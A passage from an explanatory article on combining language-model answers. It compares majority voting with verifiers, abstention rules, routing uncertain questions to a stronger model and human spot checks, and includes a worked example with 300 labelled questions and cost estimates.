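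### Checking answers instead of counting them

A verifier, such as a proof checker or a program test, checks answers without relying on the models' opinions. It can pick out one right answer among many wrong ones, so extra samples are useful even if only one of them is right. Without a verifier, extra samples only make a vote settle on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves.

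If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, a vote over a hundred samples will almost certainly be wrong. But the chance that at least one of the samples is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and a perfect verifier would find a correct sample whenever there is one. With 32 samples, the chance is still 81%.

Choosing among existing models' answers with a verifier could improve on the best single model. Of Chen's programming-contest problems, the best of 18 models solved 82.5%, while 92.1% were solved by at least one of them, so a developer who could run the test cases before choosing a solution would gain almost ten percentage points. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that always picking the right answer when either of two models had it would remove 18% to 77% of errors, depending on the models and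 the task. If no model produces the right answer, a verifier can't supply it, but it can report that every attempt failed.

When a verifier is imperfect, each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 2% of faulty programs. If no model can solve the problem, one attempt has a 2% chance of passing, but a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance that at least one passes. A developer who generates more attempts therefore needs stricter tests. A verifier also checks only what it was designed to check. For example, a registry can confirm that a software package exists but not that it is safe.

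Many answers in law, medicine or policy cannot be fully verified, but parts of them may still be checkable. Someone can look up the quotations, recalculate the sums and open the cited documents. This catches invented facts that would pass a vote, but not errors of judgement.

Another option is to examine the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for this because correlated members can behave like an echo chamber. An auditor that compares their reasoning can choose a single sound argument over several copies of a bad one. However, if the auditor is a model, it may share the misconception it is supposed to find. Asking questions in opposite forms can reveal some shared mistakes without an answer key, and voting rules that account for dependence can give duplicates less weight, but neither can replace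 a verifier.

### Declining to answer when the vote is close

An ensemble can decline to answer, or pass the question on, when the majority is weak. This works well against random error but poorly against shared error. Suppose five members answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 17% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring four matching votes instead of three cuts wrong answers from 3.7% to 0.4%. If instead each member errs 10% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest, the stricter rule cuts wrong answers only from 10.2% to 7.4%, because four or five members usually agree on the wrong answer to the hard questions. It also withholds right answers on 7.1% of the questions.

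The stricter rule, which required four of five members to agree, also removed the advantage of the more varied ensembles that Tieman and Markou selected. These ensembles answered fewer questions than the comparison ensembles and were equally accurate when they did answer.

Sending only uncertain questions to a stronger model can still save money. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and sent the questions with the least consistent answers to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger and more expensive model. On questions not used to set the consistency threshold, this was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus on the same budget. The advantage almost disappeared when Chen added enough noise to the consistency scores that they no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

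### People and random checks

A person can add a more independent opinion to an ensemble than another model can. The forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at 0.77 on average, while Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The figures come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

Adding a person whose errors are only weakly correlated with the models' can reduce error more than adding another similar model. Suppose all forecasters are equally accurate and each one's error has a variance of 1. The average of three models has an error variance of 0.85, and adding a fourth similar model lowers it only to 0.83. Adding a person instead lowers it to 0.56 if the person's errors correlate with the models' at 0.2 and the person gets as much weight as the three models together. The benefit shrinks if the person is much less accurate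 than the models or sees their forecasts before making one.

Paying people to check every answer is expensive, so teams often send them only the questions on which the models disagree. This misses the worst shared errors, where every model gives the same wrong answer. In the comparison of 3,000 facts about writing systems, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* lists 172 on which all four models gave the same answer and contradicted the reference data.

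Checking a random sample of unanimous answers can reveal errors that the models share. If 6% of unanimous answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 100 checks turn up none, the true rate is probably below 3%. The sample has to be random because choosing the answers the models seem least sure of would miss their confident mistakes. The reviewer should also answer each question before seeing the models' answer.

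Such a check corrects only the answers it samples, but it can show which kinds of question to review in full. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* sorted its 172 cases by feature and by whether the models had wrongly said yes or no. A team that found most errors in one category could have people review every answer in that category.

### A worked example with 300 labelled questions

Suppose a team has several candidate models, 300 yes-or-no questions with known answers, and about 10,000 new questions a month. The first steps below follow a workflow that Donghwan Kim recommends but has not tested as a way of choosing ensembles.

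1. Set aside 200 questions at random for the final test and use the other 100 to choose the members. Drop any model that is clearly less accurate than the best one. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 86% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so small differences mean little.
2. Among the remaining models, choose three that seldom fail together. For three members, the number of questions the vote gets wrong is the sum of the joint failures of each pair, minus twice the number that all three get wrong.
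3. Fix the three models and the voting rule, then run them on the other 200 questions.

Suppose model A was the most accurate on the first 100 questions, and the test gives these results:

| Models that are wrong | Questions | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | Right |
| A only | 10 | Right |
| B only | 12 | Right |
| C only | 14 | Right |
| A and B | 4 | Wrong |
| A and C | 4 | Wrong |
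| B and C | 6 | Wrong |
| All three | 10 | Wrong |

Model A is right on 172 questions, or 86%, and the vote is right on 176, or 88%. The formula in the second step also gives 24 wrong votes, since the pairs fail together on 14, 14 and 16 questions, and 44 − 20 = 24. The vote corrects A on ten questions and wrongly overrules it on six. With only 16 such questions, the two-point gain could easily be chance, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +6 points. If the gain stayed at two points, the team would need roughly 760 test questions to distinguish it from zero.

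The team should next reread the ten questions that every model missed, because the key may have some of the answers wrong. If all ten questions are sound, the all-wrong rate is 5%, with a lower 95% limit of 2.4%. By Chen's bound, no method of choosing among the three models' answers can then beat A by more than 97.6 − 86 = 11.6 points. If the extra models had to add 15 points to justify their cost, the team could stop here. The bound leaves plenty of room for improvement in this example, although on yes-or-no questions some of that room comes from lucky guesses.

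Before paying for three models, the team should also run A three times on each question and take the most common answer. If that also scores 88%, the three-model vote has probably removed only random error, and models B and C aren't needed.

If each call costs one cent, adding B and C costs $200 a month. A real gain of two points would prevent 200 errors a month, at a cost of $1 per error prevented. If fixing an error costs less than that, A alone is the better choice. The team has good reason to label more questions before deciding if errors are much more expensive, because the interval also includes the possibility that the vote causes more errors than it prevents.

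Human review may be a better use of the money. The models disagree on 50 of the 200 questions, and 14 of the vote's 24 errors are among those 50. At that rate, the models would disagree on 2,500 questions a month, and a reviewer who always found the right answer would correct about 700 errors by checking them. The other ten errors are in unanimous answers, so about 500 of the 7,500 unanimous answers each month would be wrong. Checking a random 4% of the unanimous answers would take 300 reviews and should find about 20 errors, enough to estimate how common they are and to look for a pattern.
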